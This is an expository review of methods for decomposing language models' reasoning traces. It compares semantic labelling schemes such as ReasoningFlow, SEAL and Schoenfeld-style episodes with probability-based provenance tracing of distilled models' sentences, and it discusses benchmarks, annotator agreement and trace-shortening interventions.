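# Model-centric and semantic decomposition of language models' reasoning

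## Reasoning traces and the ways of dividing them

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long working text before it gives its answer. To explain what such a model did on a problem, researchers usually begin by dividing this text into parts. Most use semantic decomposition, which sorts the parts by what they mean to a reader, such as planning, calculation or checking. In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead computed how probable each sentence was under several different models, sorted the sentences by those probabilities, and compared the share of each class in right and wrong answers. They call this a model-centric view, and the division it produces is a model-centric decomposition.

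### Next-token probability and the reasoning trace

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given all the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Suppose a model has just worked out an intermediate result, and the probabilities for the next token are 0.5 for "So", 0.2 for "Therefore" and 0.15 for "Wait". Much of the text that follows depends on which token is drawn, because the model usually continues to the next step after "So" and rechecks the last step after "Wait".

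The same machinery can score a text that the model did not write. A researcher feeds in the finished text and reads off, at each position, the probability of the token that actually came next. For a question q and a text of n tokens, the probability of the whole text is the product of these values:

p(x₁ … xₙ | q) = p(x₁ | q) × p(x₂ | q, x₁) × … × p(xₙ | q, x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Scoring a text takes a single pass through the model, which is much faster than generating it token by token. Scoring can also be used to compare models, because two models can give very different probabilities to the same sentence in the same place.

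The reasoning trace is the text between the question and the final answer. The training template described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on an openly released reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, puts the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another, so the trace is easy to extract. Traces are long. Li, Fan and colleagues gave 100 mathematics problems to 15 models in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025). DeepSeek-R1 averaged 9,250 tokens per response, including both trace and answer, against 690 for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that answers without a separate trace. Several commercial reasoning models show users only a summary of the trace, which is one reason studies of this kind rely heavily on open models.

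### Two kinds of training

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards requires questions whose answers a program can check. The model writes several attempts at each question, the program marks them right or wrong, and training updates the model's parameters to make the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. DeepSeek trained R1's precursor, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, this way, with 16 attempts per question. Each attempt's weight in the update was its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right and only correctness counts, each right attempt gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so a rare right attempt affects the update more than a common wrong one. The rewards depended on the final answer and the use of the tags, not on how the model reasoned in between. During training, accuracy on a mathematics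 competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the traces grew longer and came to include checks and changes of approach. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, the method works only where someone can verify an output objectively, and even there correct attempts may be too rare for the model to learn much from them.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on finished texts. Each token adds −log p to the loss, where p is the probability the model gave that token. A token with probability 0.5 adds about 0.7, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training lowers the total loss, which makes the model more likely to produce similar texts. When the texts are another model's traces, the procedure is called distillation. The model that generated the traces is the teacher. The model trained on them is called the student before this training and the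 distilled model afterwards.

DeepSeek fine-tuned a family of smaller models on about 800,000 samples curated with R1. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the company found that these models did better than small models it had trained directly with reinforcement learning. This method, called distillation, also takes much less compute, and many groups have since copied it.

Unlike a model trained on its own attempts, a distilled model learns to continue its teacher's text. On a new question it has to continue its own text, and it might do so as the teacher would or revert to the way it wrote before distillation. Liu and colleagues developed provenance tracing to determine which of the two happens in each sentence.

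### AIME and GPQA-Diamond

One of the two tests that recur in these studies is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a three-hour competition for school students who did exceptionally well in an earlier round. Its organiser, the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), sets 15 questions per sitting. Every answer is an integer from 0 to 999, so a program can mark the answers and a blind guess almost never succeeds. Benchmarks such as *AIME 2026* combine a year's two sittings into 30 problems.

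GPQA-Diamond consists of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page, these questions were selected because expert validators answered them correctly and no more than one in three non-experts did. On GPQA, PhD experts score 65% and skilled non-experts with web access score 34%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*.

AIME and GPQA-Diamond are about the right difficulty for studying small distilled models, though they no longer separate the strongest models. DeepSeek's distilled model with 7 billion parameters scored 55.5% on the 2024 AIME and 49.1% on GPQA-Diamond, so roughly half its answers were wrong and there are plenty of correct and incorrect traces to compare. By contrast, the best score on Vals AI's *AIME* leaderboard had reached 98.13% by April 2026, and Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% on GPQA-Diamond.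 A model scoring near 98% would leave hardly any failures to study. Liu and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each AIME question and 8 to each GPQA-Diamond question, for totals of 480 and 1,584 traces per model.

### Where to cut, how to sort, what to check against

Decomposing a trace requires deciding where one unit ends and the next begins. Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) surveyed the options in *TRACES* and concluded that there is no agreed method. The most common is to split the trace at blank lines, a practice that *Reasoning Jury* (2026) attributes to the vast majority of the literature. This practice rests on convention more than on evidence. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) adopts it but acknowledges that explicit validation is limited, though earlier annotation work suggests that paragraph breaks often fall where the solver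 turns to a new subgoal.

A language model asked to mark the boundaries in a reasoning trace may place them differently on each run, and may also alter the text. Cutting where a model's uncertainty about the next token is high tends to split the text between equations. Liu and colleagues cut at sentence ends, which they find by looking for closing punctuation followed by a capital letter. Single tokens would have been difficult for them to use, because two models may have different vocabularies and so split the same sentence differently.

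These rules are mechanical, so a researcher can apply them before deciding on any categories. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) instead starts a new unit whenever the solver moves from one mental operation, such as recalling a fact, to another, such as applying it, regardless of punctuation. With this method, a researcher needs some idea of what the operations are before dividing the trace.

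Once a trace has been divided, its units can be sorted by meaning or by probability. Sorting by meaning requires a list of categories and a judge to read each unit. The judge is nearly always another language model, because there are too many units for people to read. In the data of Belkhiter and colleagues, traces from a distilled model with 14 billion parameters averaged 469 units per AIME problem when split at blank lines. Sorting by probability needs no judge, but it requires access to every model in the comparison, while semantic labels need only the text.

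Finally, researchers have to compare the result with something, such as human labels on a sample or the correctness of the final answer. Belkhiter and colleagues used the point at which a model first had the right answer, which they found by stopping it after every unit and making it answer. In traces that ended correctly, the model first had the right answer after a third of the units on average. The mix of units then shifted from restating and recalling to verifying and concluding.

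An invented example shows how much two ways of sorting the same text can differ. A distilled model is asked how many positive divisors 72 has, and it writes five sentences. Each sentence has three probabilities, also invented, which give its per-token likelihood under the teacher, the student and the distilled model.

| Sentence | By meaning | Teacher | Student | Distilled | By provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
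| I need to count the positive divisors of 72. | Restating the question | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.72 | Teacher Sentence |
| The prime factorization is 72 = 2³ × 3². | Calculating | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.91 | Shared Sentence |
| So there are (3 + 1) × (2 + 1) = 12 divisors. | Calculating | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.75 | Student Sentence |
| Wait, let me check this by listing them. | Checking | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.75 | Boosted Sentence |
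| They are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 12, 18, 24, 36 and 72, which makes 12. | Checking | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.85 | Teacher Sentence |

A Teacher Sentence is clearly more likely under the teacher than under the student, and a Student Sentence is the reverse. A Shared Sentence is about equally likely under the teacher, the student and the distilled model. A Boosted Sentence is about equally likely under the teacher and the student but has a different probability under the distilled model, so the training has changed its probability.

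The two calculations are in different classes, and so are the two checks, while the restatement at the start and the list at the end are in the same class. A reader could also dispute the second column, since writing out the divisors is arguably a calculation. The probabilities aren't open to the same kind of dispute, although someone still has to decide how large a gap counts as a clear preference.

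### Two questions inside one contrast

In a short appendix, Liu and colleagues contrast their decomposition of model outputs with semantic approaches. They write that most attempts to understand model outputs break them into units people can interpret, such as natural-language concepts or predefined categories. In their view, this assumes that mapping a model's behaviour onto human-designed structures is the best way to understand it. They argue that their own decomposition is "naturally induced by the model itself" and ties the outputs directly to test performance, without a predefined list of meaningful categories. They accept that semantic analysis is important and present their method as complementary to it.

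This description combines the question of whether meaning defines the units with the separate question of whether anyone relates them to test performance. A semantic unit can have a measured relation to test scores, so all four combinations of answers are possible, and published work contains each of them.

Li and colleagues used semantic categories both to relate reasoning to performance and to describe its typical course. They sorted 410,991 sentences into eight kinds of episode, taken mostly from a theory of how people solve mathematics problems, and then compared correct with incorrect solutions. After a stretch of exploration, the correct solutions more often moved on to monitoring or fresh analysis, while the incorrect ones tended to continue the calculation or stop too early. Without using test scores, they also described how a trace typically unfolds, with analysis early, execution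 in the middle and verification increasing towards the end.

The model-centric side divides in the same way. Liu and colleagues found that Teacher Sentences were generally more frequent in correct answers than in incorrect ones. This is the link they had in mind, though like the result on exploration, it is a correlation. They also used their classes in a way that needs no scores. They analyzed a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 twice, first with R1 as the supposed teacher and then with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that had played no part in the training. With gpt-oss-120b as the supposed teacher, Teacher Sentences became the rarest class and Student Sentences were relatively common. The classes can therefore give some evidence of which model was the teacher, whether or not the distilled model answers correctly.

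The appendix cites two works as examples of the semantic approach. One is ReasoningFlow, a scheme for describing the semantic structure of traces. The other, by the same first author, is *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025), which studied passages in which a model looks back at a step and merely confirms it. The researchers had a language model identify these passages, with 80.6% accuracy against their own annotations. They found that the first words of such passages, especially "Wait", had lower probabilities than the first words of other reflections, so they blocked "wait" whenever its probability fell below a threshold. This shortened the responses of a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters by 18.7%, with no loss of accuracy. The work is hard to classify as semantic or model-centric because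 it defined the passages by meaning, but used the model's own probabilities to locate them and test scores to decide whether they were worth keeping.

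## Sorting sentences by what they mean

People already have words for what someone does while solving a problem, such as planning, guessing and checking. The case for semantic decomposition is that these words let researchers compare traces that have little else in common. Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, applied the same 28 categories to traces from 18 models and from people who solved problems aloud. In a hand-annotated sample, abstraction was strongly present in 54% of the human traces and 36% of the model traces, and self-awareness (assessing what one knows) was strongly present in 49% of the human traces and 19% of the model traces. Researchers could not make this comparison with provenance tracing, because it needs token probabilities and a person's sentences don't have them.

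A common vocabulary can also show what a field has neglected. Kargupta and colleagues applied their categories to 1,598 papers on reasoning in language models and found that more than half dealt with putting steps in order, but only 16% with self-awareness.

The other reason to sort sentences by meaning is to monitor models. *HarmThoughts*, a 2026 benchmark for detecting harmful behaviour in traces, sorts individual sentences by the pattern of reasoning they express. Someone overseeing a model can act on such a label, whereas "more probable under the teacher" doesn't indicate whether anything is wrong.

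Early studies of these behaviours often counted words such as "Wait", which shows how often a model may have rechecked something, but not what it rechecked or whether the check succeeded. *REASONINGFLOW* (Lee, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) proposed a scheme that also records these links between sentences. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) revised the scheme's labels, tested how consistently people apply them and used a language model to annotate a much larger set of traces.

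### ReasoningFlow's nodes and edges

The annotator first splits the trace into nodes. A node is usually a sentence, but a sentence with two clauses that serve different purposes becomes two nodes. For example, the annotator splits "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" before "but", because the first clause is a calculation and the second announces a check.

Each node then gets one of eight labels. Planning is a statement of what comes next, Reasoning is a new inference from earlier nodes, and Reflection is an opinion about them. A Fact is outside knowledge, such as a theorem, and a Restatement repeats something already in the text. An Assumption is a premise that may be false, an Example is an instance of a general idea, and a Conclusion is a proposed answer to the question. The question has a separate label, Context.

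Fourteen types of edge connect nodes to later nodes:

| Purpose | Edge types |
|---|---|
| Deriving content | *infer* (premise to result), *execute* (plan to the step that carries it out), *restate* (statement to its repetition), *elaborate-fact* (general fact to a more specific one), *exemplify* (concept to instance) |
| Directing the work | *proceed* (content to the plan it motivates), *verify* (statement to the plan to check it), *decompose* (plan to a smaller plan within it), *backtrack* (plan to its replacement) |
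| Commenting | *positive*, *negative*, *uncertain* (statement to an opinion about it) |
| Comparing | *support* (statement to an independent one that agrees), *attack* (statement to one that contradicts or corrects it) |

For every node, the annotator looks for the smallest set of earlier nodes that a reader would need to judge it. Edges only run forward through the text, so they can't form a loop, and the result is a directed acyclic graph. Linguists who map the structure of essays and news articles often use trees whose branches may not cross. To fit that format, Lee and colleagues would have had to delete about 42.6% of their edges, because reasoning models often return to something they wrote much earlier.

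Here is an invented trace for the question from the previous section, this time with a mistake in it.

| Node | Text | Type | Incoming edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | How many positive divisors does 72 have? | Context | none |
| 1 | The prime factorization is 72 = 2² × 3², | Reasoning | *infer* from 0 |
| 2 | but let me check that. | Planning | *verify* from 1 |
| 3 | No, it is 2³ × 3². | Reasoning | *infer* from 0, *execute* from 2, *attack* from 1 |
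| 4 | That looks right. | Reflection | *positive* from 3 |
| 5 | The number of divisors is the product of the exponents, each increased by one. | Fact | none |
| 6 | So 72 has 4 × 3 = 12 divisors. | Conclusion | *infer* from 3 and 5 |

The answer in node 6 depends on nodes 3 and 5, so the mistake in node 1 did not affect it. A program can find other checks like this one by searching for the same pattern: a statement, a plan to verify it, and a later node that follows from the plan and supports or attacks the statement. The search does not depend on the word "Wait", which never appears in this trace.

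### How consistently people and models apply the labels

Lee and colleagues tested the scheme on 31 traces that QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, wrote for questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Four of the authors labelled the traces, with two working independently on each one.

They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ. Dₒ is the rate at which the annotators disagreed, and Dₑ is the rate expected if they had assigned the same mix of labels at random. Suppose two people label 100 sentences as Reasoning or Planning and disagree on 10. If they use the two labels equally often, chance would produce 50% disagreement, and alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.50 = 0.8. If 90% of their labels are Reasoning, chance would produce only 18% disagreement, and alpha drops to 0.44. Researchers commonly treat labels as reliable when alpha is above 0.8.

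Alpha was 0.885 for node types and 0.919 for edges. The edge figure covers 122,630 pairs of nodes, including pairs with no edge between them. Nodes in these graphs typically have one or two incoming edges, so only about 2% of pairs would be connected, and two people who placed that many edges at random would still agree on about 96% of pairs. Alpha corrects for this chance agreement, so 0.919 implies roughly one disputed pair for every six edges. That is good agreement for such a fine-grained task, but the annotators had helped to design the scheme and all worked from a segmentation that one of them had prepared, so outsiders might do worse.

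Most disagreements about nodes were over whether a node counted as Reasoning. For example, one annotator gave that label to a sentence proposing to use the midpoint formula to find some coordinates, and the other labeled it Planning.

Some schemes don't produce high agreement. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) sorted whole traces into formal, everyday, mixed and undetermined reasoning. Even after relabelling, agreement measured by Cohen's kappa, a similar statistic for two annotators, was 0.48 for a reasoning model and 0.19 for a non-reasoning model with the same architecture.

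Labelling by hand is slow. For *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026), a study of models that write and repair code, annotators went through 2,290 segments in four rounds to settle on their categories, then labelled 3,943 more. Lee and colleagues wanted labels for 247,700 nodes, so they used Google's Gemini models to assign them. Their 1,260 traces came from three reasoning models and two non-reasoning models, which each worked through the 2024 AIME, GPQA-Diamond and 24 debating topics.

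On the hand-annotated traces, the best Gemini models scored an F1 of 0.865 for node types and 0.646 for edges. For edges, F1 combines precision (the share of the model's edges that the annotators also drew) with recall (the share of the annotators' edges that the model found). If precision and recall are about equal, a score of 0.646 means the model gets around a third of its edges wrong and misses around a third of the annotators' edges. A wrong node type also often leads to a wrong edge type.

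One person then corrected 30 of the automatically labelled traces. Measured against the corrected versions, the original labels scored 0.909 for nodes and 0.869 for edges. These much higher scores mostly measure how much the reviewer changed, and people who start from a plausible answer tend to leave it alone. Lee and colleagues expect that labelling from scratch would give lower scores. The same caution applies to *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026), which studies models that infer young people's mental health from online conversations. There, a person checked a model's sentence labels and agreed with them at a kappa of 0.91. The result in *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* (2026) is firmer because two people independently relabelled a sample of traces with the paper's eight categories. Their labels agreed with the models' at 0.816.

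The automatic labels for ReasoningFlow cost about $2,600, or roughly $2 per trace. The Gemini model that was best at edges failed repeatedly on 289 traces, so a cheaper one with an edge score of 0.583 labeled those instead.

### What the graphs show

Lee and colleagues compared the structure of different models' traces by counting triplets, each made up of a node type, an edge type and a second node type. They measured the distance between two models' triplet frequencies with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ. The divergence was 0.083 between the non-reasoning models Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3, but only 0.010 between QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning models from the same two families.

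Training for reasoning thus seems to have made the two families more alike, even though different companies trained them. It isn't known whether their training data overlapped. If it did, that would be a simpler explanation than a general tendency of reasoning models to converge. The traces also clustered more by subject (mathematics, science or debate) than by model.

Lee and colleagues also found that models checked intermediate steps about three times as often as they rechecked a first answer, at 19.1 checks per trace against 6.1. Earlier studies had concentrated on the rechecks, most of which repeat the first answer. Where a model explicitly corrected an intermediate step, 64% of the original steps were right, compared with 84% of the replacements. The replacements also contributed to a correct final answer more often, in 20% of cases against 5% for the original steps.

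It is plausible that the replacements were right more often than the originals, but the two percentages are odd together. If 64% of the originals and 84% of the replacements were right, both were right in at least 48% of the pairs. Two statements that really contradict each other can't both be true, so many of these "corrections" must be refinements, or else errors by the model that drew the edges or the model that judged the steps. When the researchers examined 153 steps that the judge had marked as wrong, they clearly agreed with the judge on 61% and partly agreed on another 19%.

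The most useful finding for monitoring is that models' comments on their own steps give some indication of whether those steps are correct. In the three reasoning models' mathematics and science traces, 78.1% of the steps that received a positive comment were correct, compared with 66.2% of those that received an uncertain comment and 45.6% of those that received a negative one. Negative remarks like "this seems off" would still be an unreliable way to detect errors, because nearly half of the steps that a model criticised were correct.

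Lee and colleagues repeated this analysis on DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as the annotator. The order stayed the same, but the gap between positive and negative shrank from 29 percentage points to 15, so the size of the effect depends heavily on which model assigns the labels.

The scheme also helps with statements that are false on purpose. In a proof by contradiction, the solver assumes something untrue and derives a contradiction from it, and a program that flags every false step would count the assumption as an error. The graphs contained 161 such proofs and 2,514 places where a model worked through alternative cases. Lee and colleagues also used the edges to show that most wrong steps never feed into the final answer, and they found that the edges poorly match measured causal influence between steps.

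### From a category to a shorter trace

Semantic categories can also guide changes to how a model reasons. *SEAL* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses only three: execution (working on the problem), reflection (pausing to check) and transition (switching to another approach). It cuts traces at blank lines and sorts the pieces by keyword. Pieces that start with "Alternatively" or contain a phrase like "another approach" are transitions, those that start with "Wait" or contain a phrase like "let me check" are reflections, and the rest are execution.

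These rules take almost no computation to apply, and researchers still use them. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) uses them on pruned models, which have had some of their parameters removed. However, the rules mislabel a check as execution if it contains none of the listed phrases.

On problems of similar difficulty, Chen and colleagues found that a distilled model wrote more pieces of every kind when it answered incorrectly, largely because it reflected and switched more often. They also found that in the model's deeper layers, the hidden states (the lists of numbers each layer computes for every token) at the end of execution pieces were clearly separate from the others. They averaged the hidden states for execution, subtracted the average for reflection and transition, and added the difference to the model's hidden states at every blank line as it wrote, which pushed it towards execution.

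With a distilled model of 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on 500 competition problems rose from 67.0% to 78.0%, and the average response shrank by 30%, from 4,526 tokens to 3,154. In that test the model always took its most probable next token, which can trap it in endless rechecking. When the model drew its tokens at random, as people normally run it, accuracy rose only from 79.9% to 81.6%, but responses were still 26% shorter.

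Chen and colleagues also tried making words like "wait" and "alternatively" less likely. The model then expressed more of its reflections and changes of approach using different words. This supports defining the category by meaning, since suppressing particular words left in place behaviour that the broader intervention reduced.

SEAL treats all reflections alike, whereas Liu and colleagues targeted only self-affirmation reflections, which merely confirm an earlier step. For a sample of these and other reflections, they went back to the first word and let the model continue from each of its eight most probable alternatives. Nearly all the continuations at ordinary reflections went on to check something, but those at self-affirmations varied, and some simply continued the solution. Whether the model would check at all was therefore uncertain at self-affirmations, which fits the low probabilities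 it gave to "Wait" there.

Blocking "wait" whenever its probability is below a threshold exploits this difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that thresholds up to about 0.3 remove self-affirmations while leaving most other reflections alone. Their largest savings came from much higher thresholds, as these averages over four mathematics tests show:

| Model | Length at 0.3 | Accuracy at 0.3 (points) | Length at headline threshold | Accuracy at headline threshold (points) |
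|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −6.5% | +0.3 | −18.7% (0.9) | −0.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −4.7% | +1.5 | −14.3% (0.7) | +0.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | −0.6% | +0.7 | −11.1% (0.7) | 0.0 |
| QwQ-32B | −2.6% | 0.0 | −9.1% (0.7) | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | −2.7% | −0.2 | −8.4% (0.9) | −0.6 |

A threshold of 0.9 blocks "wait" even when the model is quite confident about writing it, so it must also remove many reflections other than self-affirmation. The semantic category led to a useful intervention, but most of the main reported saving probably comes from cutting reflections in general. The saving clearly due to cutting self-affirmation is closer to the figure in the first column.

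Liu and colleagues also blocked low-probability "wait" tokens in a quarter of the practice attempts during a form of reinforcement learning that rewards short correct answers. At one setting, this training shortened the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses by 29.0% without the blocking and by 50.2% with it. Accuracy was 65.0% without the blocking and 63.6% with it, compared with 63.2% for the original model.

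### Categories from the study of people

Both of these interventions started from behaviour researchers had noticed in models, whereas Li and colleagues took their categories from the mathematician Alan Schoenfeld, who studied hundreds of hours of video of students and mathematicians thinking aloud. Schoenfeld divided their work into episodes of reading, analysing, planning, implementing, exploring and verifying, and later added monitoring, in which solvers check their progress. Li and colleagues added an eighth category, for giving the answer, because models have to state one in a set format.

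They labelled 7,067 sentences by hand and tried four language models as annotators. GPT-5 did best, matching the human label 86% of the time (a kappa of 0.83), and they used it to label the rest. The results show differences that total length would not. Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode used 11% of its tokens for verifying on competition problems and 56% on grade-school problems, although the latter presumably needed less checking.

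The episodes also cast doubt on the idea that checking is wasteful. Li and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 500 traces to predict whether the answer is right. A larger share of verification was associated with correct answers. Moving straight from exploration to verification was associated with wrong ones, perhaps because the solver had not yet settled on anything worth checking. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, had associated reflection with failure. But they counted pieces, and wrong answers are longer and so contain more pieces of every kind, whereas Li and colleagues used shares of the text and accounted for length separately. The two schemes also classify different sentences as checking.

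Kargupta and colleagues drew on a wider range of psychology. Their 28 elements fall into four groups: properties that should hold throughout the reasoning, such as logical coherence; controls, such as choosing a strategy; ways of organising knowledge, such as by cause or by space; and operations, such as working backwards from the goal. GPT-4.1 marked where each element occurred in 192,709 traces. Several elements can apply to the same passage, which is useful because a sentence often does more than one thing.

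Their main claim is that the elements models use most are not the ones most associated with correct answers. The association score is the logarithm of how many times more often an element and a correct answer occur together than they would by chance. Logical coherence appeared in 91% of traces and scored 0.091, while knowledge alignment, which means fitting the problem to what is known in its field, appeared in 20% and scored 0.234.

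This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. Logical coherence was present in 91% of traces, so it could be at most 1.1 times as common among the successful ones. That caps its score at about 0.09 with natural logarithms, or 0.14 in base 2, so it could hardly have scored much higher. Evaluation, or judging one's own progress, is better evidence for the claim because it appeared in 53.5% of traces but scored only 0.031, far below its maximum. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) likewise measures how common each of nine behaviours is separately from how strongly it is associated with success.

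Kargupta and colleagues then wrote prompts that told models to follow the sequences of elements typical of successful traces. The best result was a relative gain of 66.7%, for one model on one type of problem. The average gain across 15 models was 2.0%, and individual models ranged from +22.5% for Qwen3-14B to −52.6% for the small DeepScaleR-1.5B. These figures exclude design problems, on which every model's accuracy fell to zero. Half of each test sample consisted of questions the model had previously got wrong, so some of the gains and losses could come from asking again.

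They also acknowledge a deeper limit, which is that semantic labels can't distinguish between different underlying processes that produce the same visible behaviour. A model that writes "let me verify" may be verifying, or may be reproducing a phrase that usually appears at that point in its training texts.

All these schemes also depend on a list of categories that people chose. Researchers can revise the list, as Li and colleagues did when they added an episode for answers and the ReasoningFlow team did between its two versions. But an annotator choosing from a fixed list will put an unfamiliar kind of sentence in the closest category, and the resulting counts won't show that a category was missing.

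The categories don't show where a distilled model's wording came from. Li and colleagues observed that models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 divide their text among the eight episodes much as R1 does, and concluded that distillation can pass on the structure of reasoning as well as answers. In their figures, the shares for the 1.5-billion-parameter model differ from R1's by a total of 14.5 percentage points, but from those of QwQ-32B, which was not its teacher, by only 8.8. The larger distilled models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, are also closer to QwQ-32B, possibly because all of them were built on Qwen models. Someone trying to identify the teacher from the mix of episodes alone would therefore choose the wrong model.

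## Sorting sentences by the model they come from

Exact wording may be a better clue to a model's teacher than the mix of episodes, and token probabilities are sensitive to wording. Liu and colleagues use these probabilities in provenance tracing, which classifies every sentence of a distilled model's trace.

To test whether a distilled model still writes as its teacher would, Liu and colleagues let the distilled model write the whole trace and use the other models only to score it. Stopping the distilled model after each sentence and comparing its next sentence with the teacher's would be more direct, but with hundreds of sentences per trace it would take a great deal of computing. Someone would also have to decide whether two differently worded sentences amount to the same step.

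### From a trace to three probabilities

The distilled model answers the test questions, and a program splits each response wherever closing punctuation is followed by a capital letter. The program treats special tokens, such as the marker that opens the trace, as separate units. The splitting rule works better for English prose than for mathematics, because a sentence that begins with a numeral or a lower-case variable stays attached to the one before it. For example, "The sum is 12. x must therefore be 4." counts as one unit.

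The teacher, the student and the distilled model then score the response. All three are given the same preceding text, including any mistakes the distilled model has already made. The teacher's probabilities therefore show how likely it would be to write a given sentence after that text, which it might never have produced itself.

To get one number per sentence, Liu and colleagues take the geometric mean of its token probabilities:

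p = exp[(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n]

Multiplying the token probabilities would make every long sentence look improbable. If each token has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.59 for five tokens and 0.12 for twenty, while the geometric mean is 0.9 at both lengths.

Here is a four-token sentence with invented probabilities:

| Model | "Let" | "me" | "recount" | "." | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
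| Teacher | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Student | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Distilled | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

In this example, all three models split the sentence into the same tokens. A model with a different vocabulary might split "recount" into "re" and "count", so Liu and colleagues compare whole sentences.

Averaging over a sentence doesn't fully solve the problem, because the average still depends on the number of tokens. Suppose two models give a sentence the same total probability, 1 in 16. If one model splits it into four tokens and the other into six, the geometric means of the token probabilities are 0.50 and 0.63. That gap is enough for the rule described below to attribute the sentence to one of the models, even though both give it the same probability. Differences in token count this large are probably rare in ordinary prose and more common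 in numbers and formulas.

*Objective vs. Search* (2026) notes the same bias in token-level perplexity (the reciprocal of the geometric mean), which puts vocabularies that produce fewer tokens at a disadvantage. The usual remedy is to divide the total log-probability by the length of the text in bytes, which is the same for every model. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that even this measure gives models that have learned nothing different scores depending on their vocabulary. But the measure does give equal scores to equal predictions, which is what provenance tracing needs. The student and the distilled model normally share a vocabulary, so the bias affects only comparisons with the teacher.

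### The four-way rule

The rule uses two thresholds, α and β, and applies four tests in a fixed order:

1. If all three probabilities are within α of one another, the sentence is a Shared Sentence.
2. Otherwise, if the teacher's probability exceeds the student's by more than β, it is a Teacher Sentence.
3. Otherwise, if the student's probability exceeds the teacher's by more than β, it is a Student Sentence.
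4. Otherwise, it is a Boosted Sentence.

In the example above, the student's probability of 0.44 is far from the other two values, so the sentence isn't Shared. The teacher's probability is nearly 0.4 higher than the student's, and Liu and colleagues never set β above 0.2, so the sentence would be a Teacher Sentence in all their analyses.

The label compares two models. The student in the example assigns the sentence a fairly high probability, 0.44 per token, and could well have generated it before distillation. Liu and colleagues also note that a Teacher Sentence need not be new to the student.

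Ten annotators looked at line charts of the three probabilities across a response and picked out the sentences where the differences seemed negligible. Rounding the value implied by their judgments gave α = 0.1.

To choose β, Liu and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 0.2 in steps of 0.05 on three distilled models. At each value, they computed each class's share of every trace and drew a histogram of those shares for each class. They looked for the value that best separated the classes, meaning the one where the histograms overlapped least. Two of the models came from DeepSeek. The third, LIMO-v2, came from the research group GAIR, which fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 800 examples. Because those examples came from more than one teacher, Liu and colleagues analysed LIMO-v2 once with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher and once with QwQ-32B.

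| Distilled model | β on AIME 2024 | β on GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| LIMO-v2, with QwQ-32B as teacher | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| LIMO-v2, with DeepSeek-R1 as teacher | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The appendix lists the last value as a second one for AIME, presumably by mistake.

A threshold that makes the classes' shares easy to tell apart may not assign most sentences correctly, and there are no sentences of known origin to check it against. The automated search that Liu and colleagues run on training data shows the difficulty. There is no distilled model at that stage, so Shared and Boosted Sentences merge into a single class of Common Sentences. The program raises β step by step and keeps the value at which the two classes' histograms overlap least, but it stops once Common Sentences outnumber Teacher Sentences on average.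 Some limit is needed because with β close to 1 almost every sentence would be Common and the histograms would hardly overlap. However, this limit favours thresholds at which Teacher Sentences are at least as frequent as Common ones.

The size of each class therefore depends partly on how the researchers chose β. It is risky to conclude from these labels that, say, half of a model's sentences come from its teacher, or to compare shares between models with different thresholds. Comparisons at a single threshold are safer. Liu and colleagues report that the differences they found between correct and incorrect answers kept the same direction when they varied β.

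### Where the rule goes wrong

Three invented cases, with α at 0.1 and β at 0.15, show how the labels can mislead:

| Teacher | Student | Distilled | Class | What the label misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.60 | Boosted | The teacher's probability is 50 times the student's |
| 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Boosted | Distillation raised nothing |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Teacher | Distillation changed nothing |

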